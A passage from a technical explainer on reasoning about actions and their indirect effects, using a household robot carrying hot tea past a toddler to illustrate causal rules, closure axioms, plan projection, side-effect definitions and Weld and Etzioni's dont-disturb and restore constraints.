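The definition of "carries" can also give a definite answer where it shouldn't. It is an "if and only if", so the robot carries nothing except its parts, its riders and what they carry. A tea towel caught in the robot's wheel is not in, on, held by or part of the robot, so the definition implies that the robot does not carry it. With the closure axiom, one can then prove that the towel stays in the kitchen. Adding Thielscher's "attached to" as another way of being a rider would change the answer to "undecided" for any object whose attachment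 nobody has checked.

### How a constraint can point to the wrong effect

A carried object is always where its carrier is. Logicians call a rule like this, which holds in every state, a *state constraint*. One simple approach is to give a program only the direct effects and the constraints, and have it make only the further changes needed to satisfy the constraints.

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, shows the difficulty with a circuit. Two switches and a bulb are in series, so the light is on if and only if both switches are closed:

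sw1 ∧ sw2 ↔ light

Suppose switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. If someone closes switch 1, the resulting state violates the constraint. Either turning the light on or opening switch 2 would repair it. Both repairs are equally small, and the constraint doesn't determine which one happens. It implies that if switch 1 is closed and the light is off, then switch 2 is open. Someone looking at the circuit can use this to infer the position of switch 2, but it doesn't reliably predict what closing switch 1 will do.

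A household robot can run into the same problem. In Ginsberg and Smith's "stuffy room" example, a room has two ventilation ducts in the floor. A duct is blocked if something is on it, and the room is stuffy if both are blocked. If both are blocked and a robot moves the television off one, we expect that duct to open and the room to become fresh. But a newspaper could also slide onto the duct, keeping it blocked and the room stuffy. Schubert points out that minimising change makes the ducts act as "object attractors", because moving the newspaper avoids two other changes, the duct opening and the room becoming fresh.

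In the box example, the constraint alone would allow the cup either to move to L2 or to drop out of the box and stay at L0. Schubert's proof rules out the second outcome with a closure axiom for "in" that does not include walking among its explanations. The same method works for the circuit. If switch 2 changes only when someone toggles it, it stays closed, and the constraint then implies that the light comes on. Constraints are therefore safe to use when closure axioms fix everything that should not change, but an engineer who relies on minimal change instead lacks this protection.

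### Causal rules

Another remedy is to write down the direction of causation. In 1995 Fangzhen Lin, and separately Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, proposed theories in which a change counts as an indirect effect only if something causes it, not just if a constraint implies it. In 2002, *A Constructive Approach to the Ramification Problem*, by Van Belleghem, Denecker and Theseider Dupré, described the need for explicit causal laws as acknowledged in the field.

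Thielscher's rules have the form "e causes r if condition". For the circuit, one of them is:

sw1 causes light if sw2

A program first applies the direct effect, closing switch 1, and treats the result as an intermediate state. It then looks for a rule whose cause is among the effects so far, whose condition is true and whose result is still false. The rule above fits, so the light comes on, and the program adds this to the effects. If a light detector is active, the light may trigger it through another rule. The program continues until the state satisfies the constraints. No rule leads from the light being off to switch 2 opening, so switch 2 stays closed.

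The record of effects is necessary because the intermediate state may not contain enough information. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both be closed. If someone closes one switch while the other is closed, the other should open. The intermediate state has both switches closed regardless of which one was closed first, so only the record shows which one just moved.

An engineer could avoid causal rules by writing a separate description of the action for every combination of circumstances. Thielscher calculates that a switch shared by n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb, would need 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits. He also shows how to generate causal rules from the constraints if someone states which fluents can influence which others. For the circuit, they would state that switches influence the light but not each other.

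One action can set off a long chain of effects. In Thielscher's example, someone turns off a light, a person in the dark runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set's implosion activates the fire alarm. He suggests, as an informal guide, that one step should include what happens until somebody could intervene. This suits safety work. The cup moves with the tray in the same step because nobody can act in between, but a toddler pulling the cup off the table is a later event because a parent may have time to stop her.

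### Compiling constraints into successor state axioms

Sheila McIlraith's method removes the need to apply rules one by one. Her paper *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (1997) uses the example of a power plant where a pump fills a pipe called a header. One constraint is that water enters the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply work normally. When an operator turns on the pump, minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump fails.

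McIlraith reads each constraint in one direction only, so it can change the fluent after the arrow but none of those before it. Turning on the pump therefore brings water and does not break anything. Her procedure then builds a successor state axiom for each fluent much as Reiter's does, with the same completeness assumption, except that constraints as well as actions can make the fluent true or false.

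For the cup, suppose that the robot never picks it up directly, and that two constraints apply. A cup on a tray is where the tray is, and is not where the tray is not. The procedure first produces an intermediate axiom:

at(C, p, do(a, s)) ↔ (on(C, T, do(a, s)) ∧ at(T, p, do(a, s))) ∨ (at(C, p, s) ∧ ¬(on(C, T, do(a, s)) ∧ ¬at(T, p, do(a, s))))

After an action, the cup is at p if it is on the tray and the tray is at p. It is also at p if it was there before, unless it is on the tray and the tray is elsewhere. The last step replaces the conditions on the state after the action with conditions on the state before it, so that an engineer can work out the result without further reasoning about constraints.

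The method works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the dependencies between fluents contain no circles. The engineer must be able to sort the fluents into layers so that each constraint changes a fluent in a higher layer than those it depends on. The general rule about carried objects fails this test because it has at(x, p) on both sides of the arrow. Giving the robot, tray and cup separate location fluents solves the problem here, because the robot's location then determines the tray's, which determines the cup's. Circles do occur in real machines, for instance when two gearwheels turn each other. In a careless theory, each wheel's turning may then explain the other's with no motor running. Strass and Thielscher (2010) add a formula for each loop to prevent this.

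An action's direct and indirect effects must also never make a fluent both true and false. Someone has to decide which constraints describe effects and which describe obstacles. In the power plant, for example, the pump and manual filling can't both be on. McIlraith treats this as an obstacle, so an operator can't turn on the pump during manual filling. She has no provably correct way to sort constraints automatically, only intuitions from experience.

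An engineer who treats a constraint the wrong way can miss a breakage. Suppose a vase is standing where the tray should go, and a constraint states that two objects can't occupy the same spot. If the engineer treats the constraint as an obstacle, the robot can't put the tray down according to the model. But if the real robot has no sensor that would stop it, the tray pushes the vase off the table. In that case, the engineer should have treated the constraint as a source of effects.

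The finished axioms may also be very long. In McIlraith's small example, only one action, stopping the siphon, affects the water directly, but the final axiom for the water mentions ten actions. She recommends keeping the intermediate axioms when their length becomes a problem.

### Uncertain outcomes and simultaneous actions

Some actions, unlike those so far, have more than one possible outcome. In a variant of the shooting problem, Joe loads a gun, spins its chamber and fires at a turkey. Schubert lists spinning as a possible explanation for the gun becoming unloaded, but gives it no effect axiom, so we can't conclude that the gun is still loaded or that the turkey dies. Thielscher gets a similar result by writing two descriptions of spinning, one in which the gun becomes unloaded and one in which nothing changes. Both apply to a loaded gun, so there are two possible next states.

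In *Explaining Explanation Closure*, Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas generate closure axioms automatically for such actions. They mark the fluents that an action may affect and do not assume that these fluents persist while the action lasts. Like Schubert's hand-written axioms, their method leaves undecided whether a dropped object of unknown fragility breaks. It does not cover indirect effects or simultaneous actions.

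If the cup can slide off the tray while the robot walks, the engineer should add walking to the actions that can make on(C, T) false. It then no longer follows that the cup reaches the hall on the tray, so the list of side effects needs one entry for the cup arriving on the tray and another for it sliding off.

Simultaneous actions need a different form of closure axiom. In Schubert's example, a man walks across a room while a robot picks up a box containing a ginger cat and carries it away. To show that the cat is still ginger, Schubert states that an object loses its colour during a plan only if someone paints or dyes it as part of the plan. The parts of this plan are two walks and a pick-up, so the cat keeps its colour. The proof does not depend on the order or timing of these parts.

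Proving that simultaneous actions succeed is harder because they may interfere with each other. Schubert assigns each movement a corridor of floor space and assumes that movements in separate corridors do not disturb each other. With a toddler loose in the hall, the engineer can't assume that the child's path is separate from the robot's. Simultaneous actions can also have a joint effect that differs from their separate effects. Schubert cites work by Michael Gelfond and colleagues in which lifting a soup bowl with one hand spills the soup, but lifting it with both hands does not.

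### When a parent can move the cup

Outside changes cause little trouble if they are predictable. Schubert includes an axiom that the sun will have risen by eight o'clock, whatever anyone does. An engineer could write a similar axiom for a door that always swings shut after ten seconds. But a parent who may or may not pick up the cup makes several of the tray's closure axioms false.

| Change | Explanation with only the robot acting | What a parent adds |
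|---|---|---|
| C is no longer on T | the robot picks up C | the parent picks up C |
| C leaves its location | the robot walks while carrying C | the parent walks while carrying C |
| The robot no longer holds T | the robot puts down T | the parent takes T from it |
| The door is no longer open | the robot closes it | the parent closes it |
| C comes within the toddler's reach | the robot moves C | the parent moves C |

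Adding the parent's actions makes the axioms true again, but the proofs no longer work. The cup leaves the tray only if someone picks it up, and the parent could have done so while the robot was walking. The same difficulty arises in Schubert's example of money in his pocket. Adding theft to the explanations for its loss would not help, because waiting for a bus does not rule out theft.

The missing premise is action closure, a statement of which relevant actions occurred. When the robot was the only agent, the notation do(a, s) implied this premise, since it stands for the state that results when a is the only action. In his later paper, Schubert states the premise explicitly as an *action chronicle*, a list of who did what and when, with the claim that the list is complete.

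A chronicle can be quite limited. In one of his examples, a car disappears at some point during two days and nights, and can vanish only on a night when its owner leaves it in his garage. Knowing which nights those were is enough to rule out a daytime theft, and nothing else that happened matters. For the tray, the engineer needs only this:

From the start of step 2 to the end of step 5, nobody except the robot picks up or takes hold of T or C.

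The toddler may walk about, and the parent may read or cook.

A chronicle can also be conditional. In another variant of the shooting, the turkey hides when it hears the gun being loaded, unless it is deaf. Nobody knows whether it is deaf, so it ends up either deaf and dead, or hearing and alive. Similarly, an engineer could write that the parent takes the cup if they notice the robot leaving with it, and then work out what happens if they notice and if they don't.

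Action closure requires the engineer to make an assumption about what people will do. Schubert argues that practical certainty is enough, and that someone who is present can often tell which relevant actions have taken place. But an engineer who analyses a plan beforehand can't see which actions will take place. Someone must tell the parent not to touch the tray, or have the robot check that the cup is still there. If the assumption is false, the proof's conclusion can be wrong even when its logic is valid.

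Schubert suggests using probabilities where nobody can make the promise. People know that a penny left on a pavement is much more likely than a dollar bill to still be there a day later, partly because they know what passers-by do when they see either. A family may similarly know how often someone takes a cup from a passing tray.

### The cup arrives in the hall

An engineer can use these pieces to trace what happens to the cup during the tray plan. The derivation assumes that the chronicle above holds and that the cup does not slide.

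1. After step 2 the robot is holding T. Only picking up C could take it off the tray, and the robot picked up T, so C is still on T.
2. The robot walks to the doorway and then to the hall. It does not put down T, and nobody takes T or C. The robot therefore carries T, T carries C, and all three are in the hall.
3. In step 5 the robot puts T on the low table. C is still on T, and neither object leaves the hall, because only walking moves things between places.

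If an object can be in only one place at a time, it also follows that the cup is no longer in the kitchen.

Whether the toddler can reach it depends on the table. To avoid having to predict where she will be, the engineer can count an object as within her reach if she could touch it from anywhere in the hall where she can stand. Suppose that the table is 50 centimetres deep, and that a toddler of her height can touch things 55 centimetres in from the edge. She can then reach anything on it, including a cup on a tray, which justifies a causal rule:

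on(T, table) causes reach(C) if on(C, T)

Step 5 makes on(T, table) true, and on(C, T) is already true, so the fluent reach(C), which was false at the start, becomes true. The hot tea is now within the toddler's reach, although the cup does not appear in the goal or in the description of any action in the plan.

Now suppose that the parent makes no promise and may take the cup as the robot passes. The engineer can no longer prove that the tea comes within reach, but can't prove that it stays out of reach either, so the entry must stay on the list as a possible effect. The consequence is worse for claims that something won't change. The claim "The door stays open until the robot has gone through" also depended on nobody else acting, so the engineer must now withdraw it or find another way to keep the door open.

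## Computing every change over a whole plan

Following the cup into the hall took three steps of reasoning about one object, but a list of side effects must cover every fact in the model. A *ground fact* is a fluent whose variables stand for particular things, such as at(C, hall). The tray model has 24 ground facts if the tray and cup can rest only on the counter, the table or each other. Twelve describe where the robot, tray, cup and toddler are, six what rests on what, two what the robot is holding and two what the toddler can reach. The other two are open(door) and blocked(doorway).

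In logic, *projection* is the task of working out what will be true after a sequence of actions. An engineer can do it forwards, by updating the state one action at a time, or backwards, by turning a question about the end of the plan into a question about its start.

### Working forwards

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, write the STRIPS update as a formula in which a state s is the set of all true facts:

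δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), if Pre(a) ⊆ s

If the preconditions of action a are all in s, the next state is s without the facts on the delete list and with the facts on the add list. If a precondition is missing, there is no next state. The formula keeps every unlisted fact, which is how an engineer could lose track of the hot tea. A program that looks for side effects therefore has more to do. For each action in the plan, it should:

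1. Check the preconditions. If one is false, or the program can't prove it, stop and report the step.
2. Apply the direct effects.
3. Apply the causal rules until none of them produces a further change.
4. Keep the old value of every other fact if a closure axiom rules out a change, and mark the fact as questionable if not.
5. Record every fact whose value differs from its value before the action, along with the step and the rule responsible.

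In step 3 of the tray plan, the robot walks to the doorway, which it can do because the door is open. The direct effects are that the robot is at the doorway and no longer in the kitchen. The causal rules then update the locations of the tray and the cup, and make blocked(doorway) true because a robot in the doorway obstructs it. The program records seven changes and carries every other fact forward, including that the cup is on the tray.

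A similar method works when the engineer knows only part of the state. Martin and Thielscher's *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX* describes FLUX, a programming language that represents a state as a list of known facts plus a variable for everything else. In their example, blocks A and C are on a table, B is on C, and a robot moves A onto B. The program replaces one fact about A. The facts about B and C stay in the list, so nobody has to prove that they still hold, and the variable still stands for whatever else was true.

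### Working backwards from one question

The backward method, *regression*, uses successor state axioms to remove the plan's actions from a question, starting with the last (Hofmann, 2023, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*). Each pass replaces a fluent with the right-hand side of its axiom.

Suppose we want to know whether the door is open after step 5. Step 5 puts down a tray, which neither opens nor closes the door, so the question becomes whether the door is open after step 4. Steps 4, 3 and 2 don't open or close the door either, so we only need to know whether it is open after step 1. Step 1 opens the door, so it is open after step 5, whatever its position at the start.

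Asking whether the cup is in the hall after step 5 leads to a condition on the initial state:

on(C, T) ∨ at(C, hall)

The cup ends up in the hall if and only if it started on the tray or in the hall. Reiter proved that regression gives exactly the answers that follow from the full set of axioms. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) explains that the rewritten question can be answered using only the facts about the initial state and the axioms about the names of actions.

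If an action's effects never depend on the state, as with the door, regression adds at most linear complexity, according to Hofmann. But when effects do depend on the state, as when walking moves the cup only if it is on the tray, the rewritten question can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For example, if every pass replaced each fluent with two others, a question about a 20-step plan would end up with more than a million fluents.

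Regression also has to start again for each question, whereas a single forward pass is enough for all of them. Listing side effects requires an answer for every fact, so working forwards is better for that task. It also suits a robot that has already performed thousands of actions. Regression takes less computation for a single question about a short plan, and it also identifies the initial facts on which a hazard depends.

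Hofmann notes that describing the updated state in forward computation may in general require second-order logic, which is more powerful than the logic used for the axioms so far. A model with a finite list of ground facts, all with known values, avoids this problem.

### Facts that no step can change

A closure axiom is about a single action. Schubert's *serial plan lemma* extends it to whole plans. If a fact has different values at the start and end of a plan, then at least one step is an action that the closure axiom allows as an explanation for the change. This is because the value must have changed during some step, and the closure axiom applies to that step.

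So if no step in the plan could explain a change in a fact, the fact keeps its value. This is true at every point in the plan, since the first few steps of a plan are also a plan. The cup can leave the tray only if the robot picks up the cup, and the robot picks up only the tray, so the cup stays on the tray. One pass through the plan is therefore enough to show that a fact keeps its value, however long the plan is.

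Schubert gives the example of a robot that delivers letters. Before delivering letter x, the robot only has to note that x was in its bag at the start and that it has not yet delivered x. It doesn't need to prove after each delivery that the remaining letters are still in the bag.

When a possible explanation does occur, the lemma doesn't show whether the fact changed, so Schubert's program marks the fact with a question mark, which hides its old value from later steps. To go directly from an action to the facts it might change, the program keeps one index from each type of action to the closure axioms that list it, and another from each axiom to the facts it covers. Schubert proves that every value the program carries over follows from the axioms.

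In the tray plan, picking up the tray moves the cup, so the program checks reach(C) at step 2. If nobody has written down how high the robot carries a tray, the program can't prove whether reach(C) changes, so it marks reach(C) with a question mark. The question mark stays until step 5, when the rule about the low table makes reach(C) true. The engineer could prevent the question mark by adding that the robot carries trays 1.2 metres above the floor and that the toddler can reach no higher than 1 metre.

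Schubert argues that computing every change can be about as fast as STRIPS if few facts are at risk at each step, though he does not claim to have proved this in general. He also concedes a program that only answers questions on demand may be nearly as fast. But keeping the state up to date has another use. A robot that imagines going to the basement for a light bulb may notice that it will pass the tool shelf, and could fetch the hammer it needs for another job. Schubert suggests that a program could notice threats in the same way.

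### Comparing the start with the finish

Klassen and colleagues define a *fluent side effect* by comparing two states. Let I be the initial state, G the goal and δ(I, π) the state after plan π:

- f is a fluent side effect if f ∉ I, f ∈ δ(I, π) and f ∉ G. The fact becomes true, and the goal did not ask for it.
- ¬f is a fluent side effect if f ∈ I and f ∉ δ(I, π). The fact becomes false.

The second condition does not mention the goal because a STRIPS goal lists only facts that should be true.

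The following table applies this definition to the tray plan. It assumes that the robot carries the tray above the toddler's reach, that only the robot touches the tray, cup or door, and that the toddler stays in the hall.

| Ground fact | Start | Finish | When it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at(T, hall) | false | true | step 4 | goal |
| at(T, kitchen) | true | false | step 3 | side effect |
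| at(robot, kitchen) | true | false | step 3 | side effect |
| at(robot, hall) | false | true | step 4 | side effect |
| at(C, kitchen) | true | false | step 3 | side effect |
| at(C, hall) | false | true | step 4 | side effect |
| on(T, counter) | true | false | step 2 | side effect |
| on(T, table) | false | true | step 5 | side effect |
| open(door) | false | true | step 1 | side effect |
| reach(T) | false | true | step 5 | side effect |
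| reach(C) | false | true | step 5 | side effect |
| holding(T) | false | false | true from step 2 until step 5 | temporary |
| at(robot, doorway) | false | false | true between steps 3 and 4 | temporary |
| at(T, doorway) | false | false | true between steps 3 and 4 | temporary |
| at(C, doorway) | false | false | true between steps 3 and 4 | temporary |
| blocked(doorway) | false | false | true between steps 3 and 4 | temporary |

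Eleven of the 24 facts differ between the start and finish of the plan. One is the goal, and the other ten are fluent side effects. Eight facts never change.

The number ten means little by itself because it depends on the choice of fluents. If the engineer had given each object a single location fluent, there would be three entries about the kitchen and hall instead of six. Klassen and colleagues also look for plans with fewer side effects, but they acknowledge that counting side effects does not identify the harmful ones. The timing of the changes is more informative, because the goal is already true after step 4 and the tea comes within the toddler's reach in step 5.

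The definition misses the five temporary facts because they are false at the start and end of the plan. Someone may still need to get through the doorway while the robot is in it. The serial plan lemma has the same limitation when an engineer applies it only to the whole plan, because it implies nothing about a fact that changes and then changes back. The step-by-step record from the forward computation includes all five facts.

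The definition also attributes every difference to the plan. Klassen and colleagues point out that classical planning normally assumes nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself. If the toddler wandered into the kitchen during the plan, the formula would count her move as a side effect, even if the robot had nothing to do with it.

### Changes inside a single action

The blocked doorway appears in the table only because the engineer divided the walk into two actions. If the model had a single action, walk(kitchen, hall), the robot would be in the kitchen in one state and in the hall in the next. It would never be in the doorway in the model, so four of the five temporary facts would never become true there. A step-by-step record would not include them either, and an engineer could prove from the model that the doorway is never blocked.

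As a remedy, Hofmann describes Javier Pinto's 1994 proposal to split each lasting action into an instantaneous start and an instantaneous end. Starting the walk would make blocked(doorway) true, and ending it would make it false. The end can have a precondition about time, such as that at least ten seconds have passed since the start. The doorway then counts as blocked during the whole walk, so the blockage is recorded, but for longer than it actually lasts.

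A real robot's action often includes steps that its name doesn't mention. Hofmann's example is CAESAR, a domestic robot that must calibrate its arm before using it. The arm moves during calibration, so the robot must not calibrate near an obstacle. If the control software handles calibration as part of "pick up", these movements don't appear in the plan. Hofmann argues that formal guarantees about such details are impossible unless the model includes them.

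Quantities that change continuously are harder, because checking both ends of an action may not be enough. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, give the example of a condition that must be true throughout an interval:

t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, for t between 0 and 3

The left-hand side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but at t = 0.5 it is about −0.44. To find such a violation, a program has to work out where the expression crosses zero. If the expression is linear in time, checking the two ends is enough.

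### Changed, unchanged or undecided

A procedure is *sound* if everything it reports follows from the model and the known facts. It needs three verdicts, because the known facts may be compatible with several histories:

- **Changed:** the fact's initial and final values differ in every possible history.
- **Unchanged:** the fact keeps its value throughout every possible history.
- **Undecided:** the procedure can't establish either.

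A fact that changes and then changes back gets the separate label "temporary", as in the table.

An unknown initial fact can easily lead to the third verdict, as with the dropped object of unknown fragility. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), regression turns the question of whether object C is broken after a drop into a condition on the state before it:

fragile(C) ∨ broken(C)

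If C was intact, the answer depends entirely on the unknown fact.

The same thing happens in the tray plan if the engineer knows that the cup is in the kitchen but not whether it is on the tray. Four entries in the table then become undecided: at(C, kitchen), at(C, doorway), at(C, hall) and reach(C). No step puts the cup on the tray or takes it off, so on(C, T) is unchanged even though its value is unknown.

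The reverse can happen with the door. Suppose nobody knows whether it is open at the start, and the robot can perform step 1 either way. The door is certainly open at the end, but whether it changed is undecided, so an engineer cannot tell whether the robot will be responsible for it being open.

A STRIPS state cannot represent an unknown fact, because every fact outside the set counts as false. If an engineer leaves out on(C, T) because nobody knows whether it is true, the model treats the cup as being somewhere else. In the computed result, the hot tea then stays in the kitchen, and the list omits the most important hazard.

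Some undecided entries need a measurement, such as a look at the tray. Others may only need more computing time, because Schubert's program also adds a question mark when its proof attempts run out of time. Recording the reason next to each undecided entry would help.

### What plan validators and model checkers establish

A *plan validator* is a program that checks a finished plan against a model. The best known is VAL, which was developed for an international planning competition and checked several thousand plans there. It reads models in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. VAL computes the state after each step, and checks that preconditions are true when the robot needs them and that the goal is true at the end. For actions that take time, it also checks *invariants*, conditions that must remain true throughout the action.

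A plan that puts hot tea within a toddler's reach can pass all these checks. For VAL to reject it, someone must add "the cup is out of reach" to the goal or an invariant. An engineer can still extract the changes by comparing consecutive states in the sequence that VAL computes. VAL can also produce a step-by-step report and, for a faulty plan, advice on which conditions need to be true.

The result depends on the validator's code. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, object that VAL is hard to inspect because it implements complicated rules in C++. PDDL also has ambiguities, so two people can disagree about whether a plan is correct. Abdulaziz and Koller defined the rules for plans whose actions take time in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator follows these rules.

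The new validator and VAL agreed on every plan tested on problems from a 2014 planning competition, which is some evidence that VAL is reliable. The new validator was slower, but never took more than a second. Its proof does not cover the parser, which reads the input files, or whether the model matches the house. If a fluent is missing from the model, it will also be missing from the verified result.

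A *model checker* searches the possible histories of a model for one that violates a property, such as "the doorway is never blocked while the toddler is in the hall". One search can cover many plans, but someone has to think of the property first. Abdulaziz and Koller discuss a method by Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri that translates a planning problem and a plan into temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, so that a model checker can validate the plan. The engineer must trust both the translation and the model checker.

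### How unknown facts raise the cost

A forward pass takes little computation when the initial state is fully known and actions have definite outcomes. Each action leads to one new state, even if some of its effects are conditional, because the program can look up whether the conditions are true.

Conditional effects are harder to compute when some facts are unknown. With k independent unknown facts, the plan has 2ᵏ possible initial states, which is 1,024 for ten facts and more than a billion for thirty. Conditional effects can make the plan unfold differently from each one. *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (2011) gives this as the reason that testing a plan under all circumstances is, in general, impossible in polynomial time.

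*Conformant planning* means finding a plan that works from every possible initial state. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the example of disarming a bomb by dunking it in a toilet that may be clogged. The plan "flush, dunk" works in either case because flushing clears the toilet. According to the survey, conformant planning belongs to a higher complexity class than classical planning.

Restricting the model can reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes a planning language in which the time needed to update incomplete knowledge after an action grows only polynomially with the number of propositions in it. Schubert's question marks also take little computation, but they don't preserve the connections between facts. If the cup may or may not be on the tray, at(C, kitchen) and at(C, hall) both get a question mark at the end of the plan, and the program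 no longer records that exactly one of them is true.

An engineer can often avoid checking most of the possible initial states by using regression on the facts that matter. Suppose ten facts about the kitchen are unknown, including whether the cup is on the tray. Regression shows that whether the toddler will be able to reach the tea depends only on that fact, so the engineer has two cases to check instead of 1,024.

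## Deciding which changes are harmful and repairing the plan

The list for the tray plan has ten side effects, but it doesn't show that hot tea within a toddler's reach is more dangerous than an open door. Someone has to judge which side effects are acceptable and revise the plan if any are not.

Ashton (2022) warns in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it, because the term implies that nobody intended the harm. He would also not count the open door as a side effect, since the robot must open it to reach the hall, and law and philosophy treat a necessary means as intended. The degrees of legal culpability he lists depend partly on what a person foresaw. An engineer who reads on the list that the toddler will be able to reach the tea, and runs the plan anyway, can't later claim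 not to have foreseen the danger.

### Dont-disturb and restore

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. They chose to accept any plan that achieves the goal and satisfies certain constraints. They decided against ranking all outcomes with a utility function because a planner might have to examine every plan to find the best one.

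*Dont-disturb* protects conditions that the robot must never make false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after step j, and let W ⊨ φ mean that φ follows from W. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(φ) if, for every step j:

if W₀ ⊨ φ, then Wⱼ ⊨ φ

*Restore* is weaker. The robot may make φ false for a while, but φ must be true again after the last step, n, unless the goal G requires otherwise:

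if W₀ ⊨ φ, then Wₙ ⊨ φ or G ⊨ ¬φ

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, so the robot should refuse an order that it can't carry out safely. The goal takes priority over a restore constraint. For the tray plan, an engineer could write:

dont-disturb(¬reach(C))

restore(¬open(door))

The tea must stay out of the toddler's reach throughout the plan, and the door must be closed again at the end. If the engineer had also used dont-disturb for the door, the robot would have to refuse the whole order.

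Both constraints are relative to the state of the world when the robot starts. If someone had already left the door open, the robot would not have to close it. A robot that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so any set of them is consistent. Constraints that require a condition to be true can contradict each other, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can always detect whether they do.

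### Repairing the tray plan

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each constraint. It computes violation(e, φ), the condition under which effect e makes φ false. For step 5, which puts the tray on the low table:

violation(reach(C), ¬reach(C)) = true

The effect therefore always breaks the constraint. Once the constraint is in a standard form, one test takes time proportional to the number of facts in the action's effects times the number in the constraint. If the result is anything other than "false", the planner can respond in four ways.

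| Response | When it works | Application to the hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | fails, because the tea started out of reach |
| Confront | the effect has a condition that the planner can make false | take the cup off the tray before step 5 |
| Evade | the constraint has an alternative that the planner can make true | fails, because the constraint has no alternative |
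| Refuse | always | leave out step 5 and look for another way to achieve the goal |

Confronting works because putting down the tray brings the tea within reach only if the cup is on the tray. The planner adds the subgoal ¬on(C, T), and the robot moves the cup to the kitchen counter before it picks up the tray. This satisfies the constraint and the goal, at(T, hall), but the tray arrives without the tea that someone in the hall was waiting for, because the goal specified only the tray's location.

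Evading becomes possible if the engineer relaxes the constraint to "the tea is out of reach or has cooled":

violation(reach(C), ¬reach(C) ∨ cool(C)) = ¬cool(C)

Putting down the tray now breaks the constraint only if the tea is still hot, so the robot can wait in the kitchen until the tea has cooled. This requires adding a new fluent, cool(C), and a waiting action to the model.

If the planner leaves out step 5, the plan ends with the robot standing in the hall, holding the tray above the toddler's reach. This also satisfies the goal. If the parent wants the tray on a surface, the engineer has to add that to the goal and give the robot somewhere safer to put it, such as a shelf 1.4 metres above the floor. Any repair means computing the list of effects again, since the new steps have effects of their own.

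The planner treats the open door differently. It first finds a plan that satisfies the goal and the dont-disturb constraints, then adds clean-up goals for anything it should restore. Here it adds ¬open(door), and the robot closes the door from the hall. If the planner can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. For example, if the door has no handle on the hall side, the robot leaves it open, even if it could have gone through the dining room without opening any door. They argue that the problem is rare in kitchens and software because most actions there are reversible.

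### What the constraints assume

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the robot knows the whole initial state, that only the robot changes anything, and that every action has completely predictable effects. They also required each action's description to list every fact it changes, so their planner doesn't derive indirect effects. If an engineer writes only that putting down the tray ends holding(T) and begins on(T, table), the violation test will detect no violation. The engineer should therefore run the test on the full list of changes from the forward computation, which includes the indirect ones.

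The effect of an unknown fact depends on when it is unknown. If nobody can prove after step 2 that the tea is still out of reach, then W₂ does not imply ¬reach(C) and the plan violates the constraint, so the definition errs on the side of safety. But if nobody knows at the *start* whether the toddler can reach the tea, then W₀ does not imply ¬reach(C), and the constraint requires nothing. Weld and Etzioni's assumption of complete knowledge rules out this case, but it may arise in a real kitchen. An engineer should therefore determine the initial value of every protected fact before relying on the constraint.

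The constraints also apply only to the robot's own actions. If the robot puts the tray on a high shelf and a visitor moves it to the low table, the robot has still satisfied dont-disturb(¬reach(C)). Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints so that the robot would also prevent harm by other people. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying", and thought the robot might spend all its time checking for danger instead of working.

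### Conditions that must never be true

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues study a stricter constraint in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*. An *avoid condition* must be false in every state of the plan, including the first.

The difference matters when the danger already exists. Suppose someone has left the hot tea on the low table, and a parent sends the robot to take it away. If reach(C) is an avoid condition, every plan fails because the condition is true at the start, so the robot can't remove the tea. Using dont-disturb(¬reach(C)) instead allows the robot to remove it. Avoid conditions suit dangers that are certain to be absent at the start, or that the engineer wants to rule out before the robot may begin any plan.

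An engineer can enforce an avoid condition by adding its negation to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. In tests by Steinmetz and colleagues, this method solved only 43 of 573 problems for which any valid plan was acceptable, because rewriting the conditions made the models very large. A planner that discarded every state in which the condition was true solved 271.

They also looked for *traps*, which are sets of states from which the robot can't reach the goal without passing through the avoid condition. Suppose the parent wants the tray on a surface, the low table is the only surface in the hall, and the door locks behind the robot. Once the robot is in the hall with the loaded tray, it's in a trap, although nothing dangerous has happened yet. Looking for traps helped little with solvable problems, but it increased the number of problems the planner could prove unsolvable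 from 83 to 139 out of 290. Such a proof is useful to a safety engineer because it shows that more planning won't help and that someone has to change the goal, the robot or the room.

### Minimising every change

All these methods require someone to name the danger beforehand. Klassen and colleagues looked for a way to plan when nobody has done so. Their simplest proposal is a *fluent-preserving* plan, which has as few fluent side effects as possible, so that the robot leaves the world much as it found it.

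Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues find a plan with the fewest side effects by adding bookkeeping actions to the planning problem. Once the goal is true, a special action ends the real plan. For each fact outside the goal, the planner must then perform one of two actions. One costs 0 and is available only if the fact has its original value. The other costs 1 and is available only if the value has changed. The total cost equals the number of side effects, so any planner that minimises cost also minimises side effects. They prove that this method is correct in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*.

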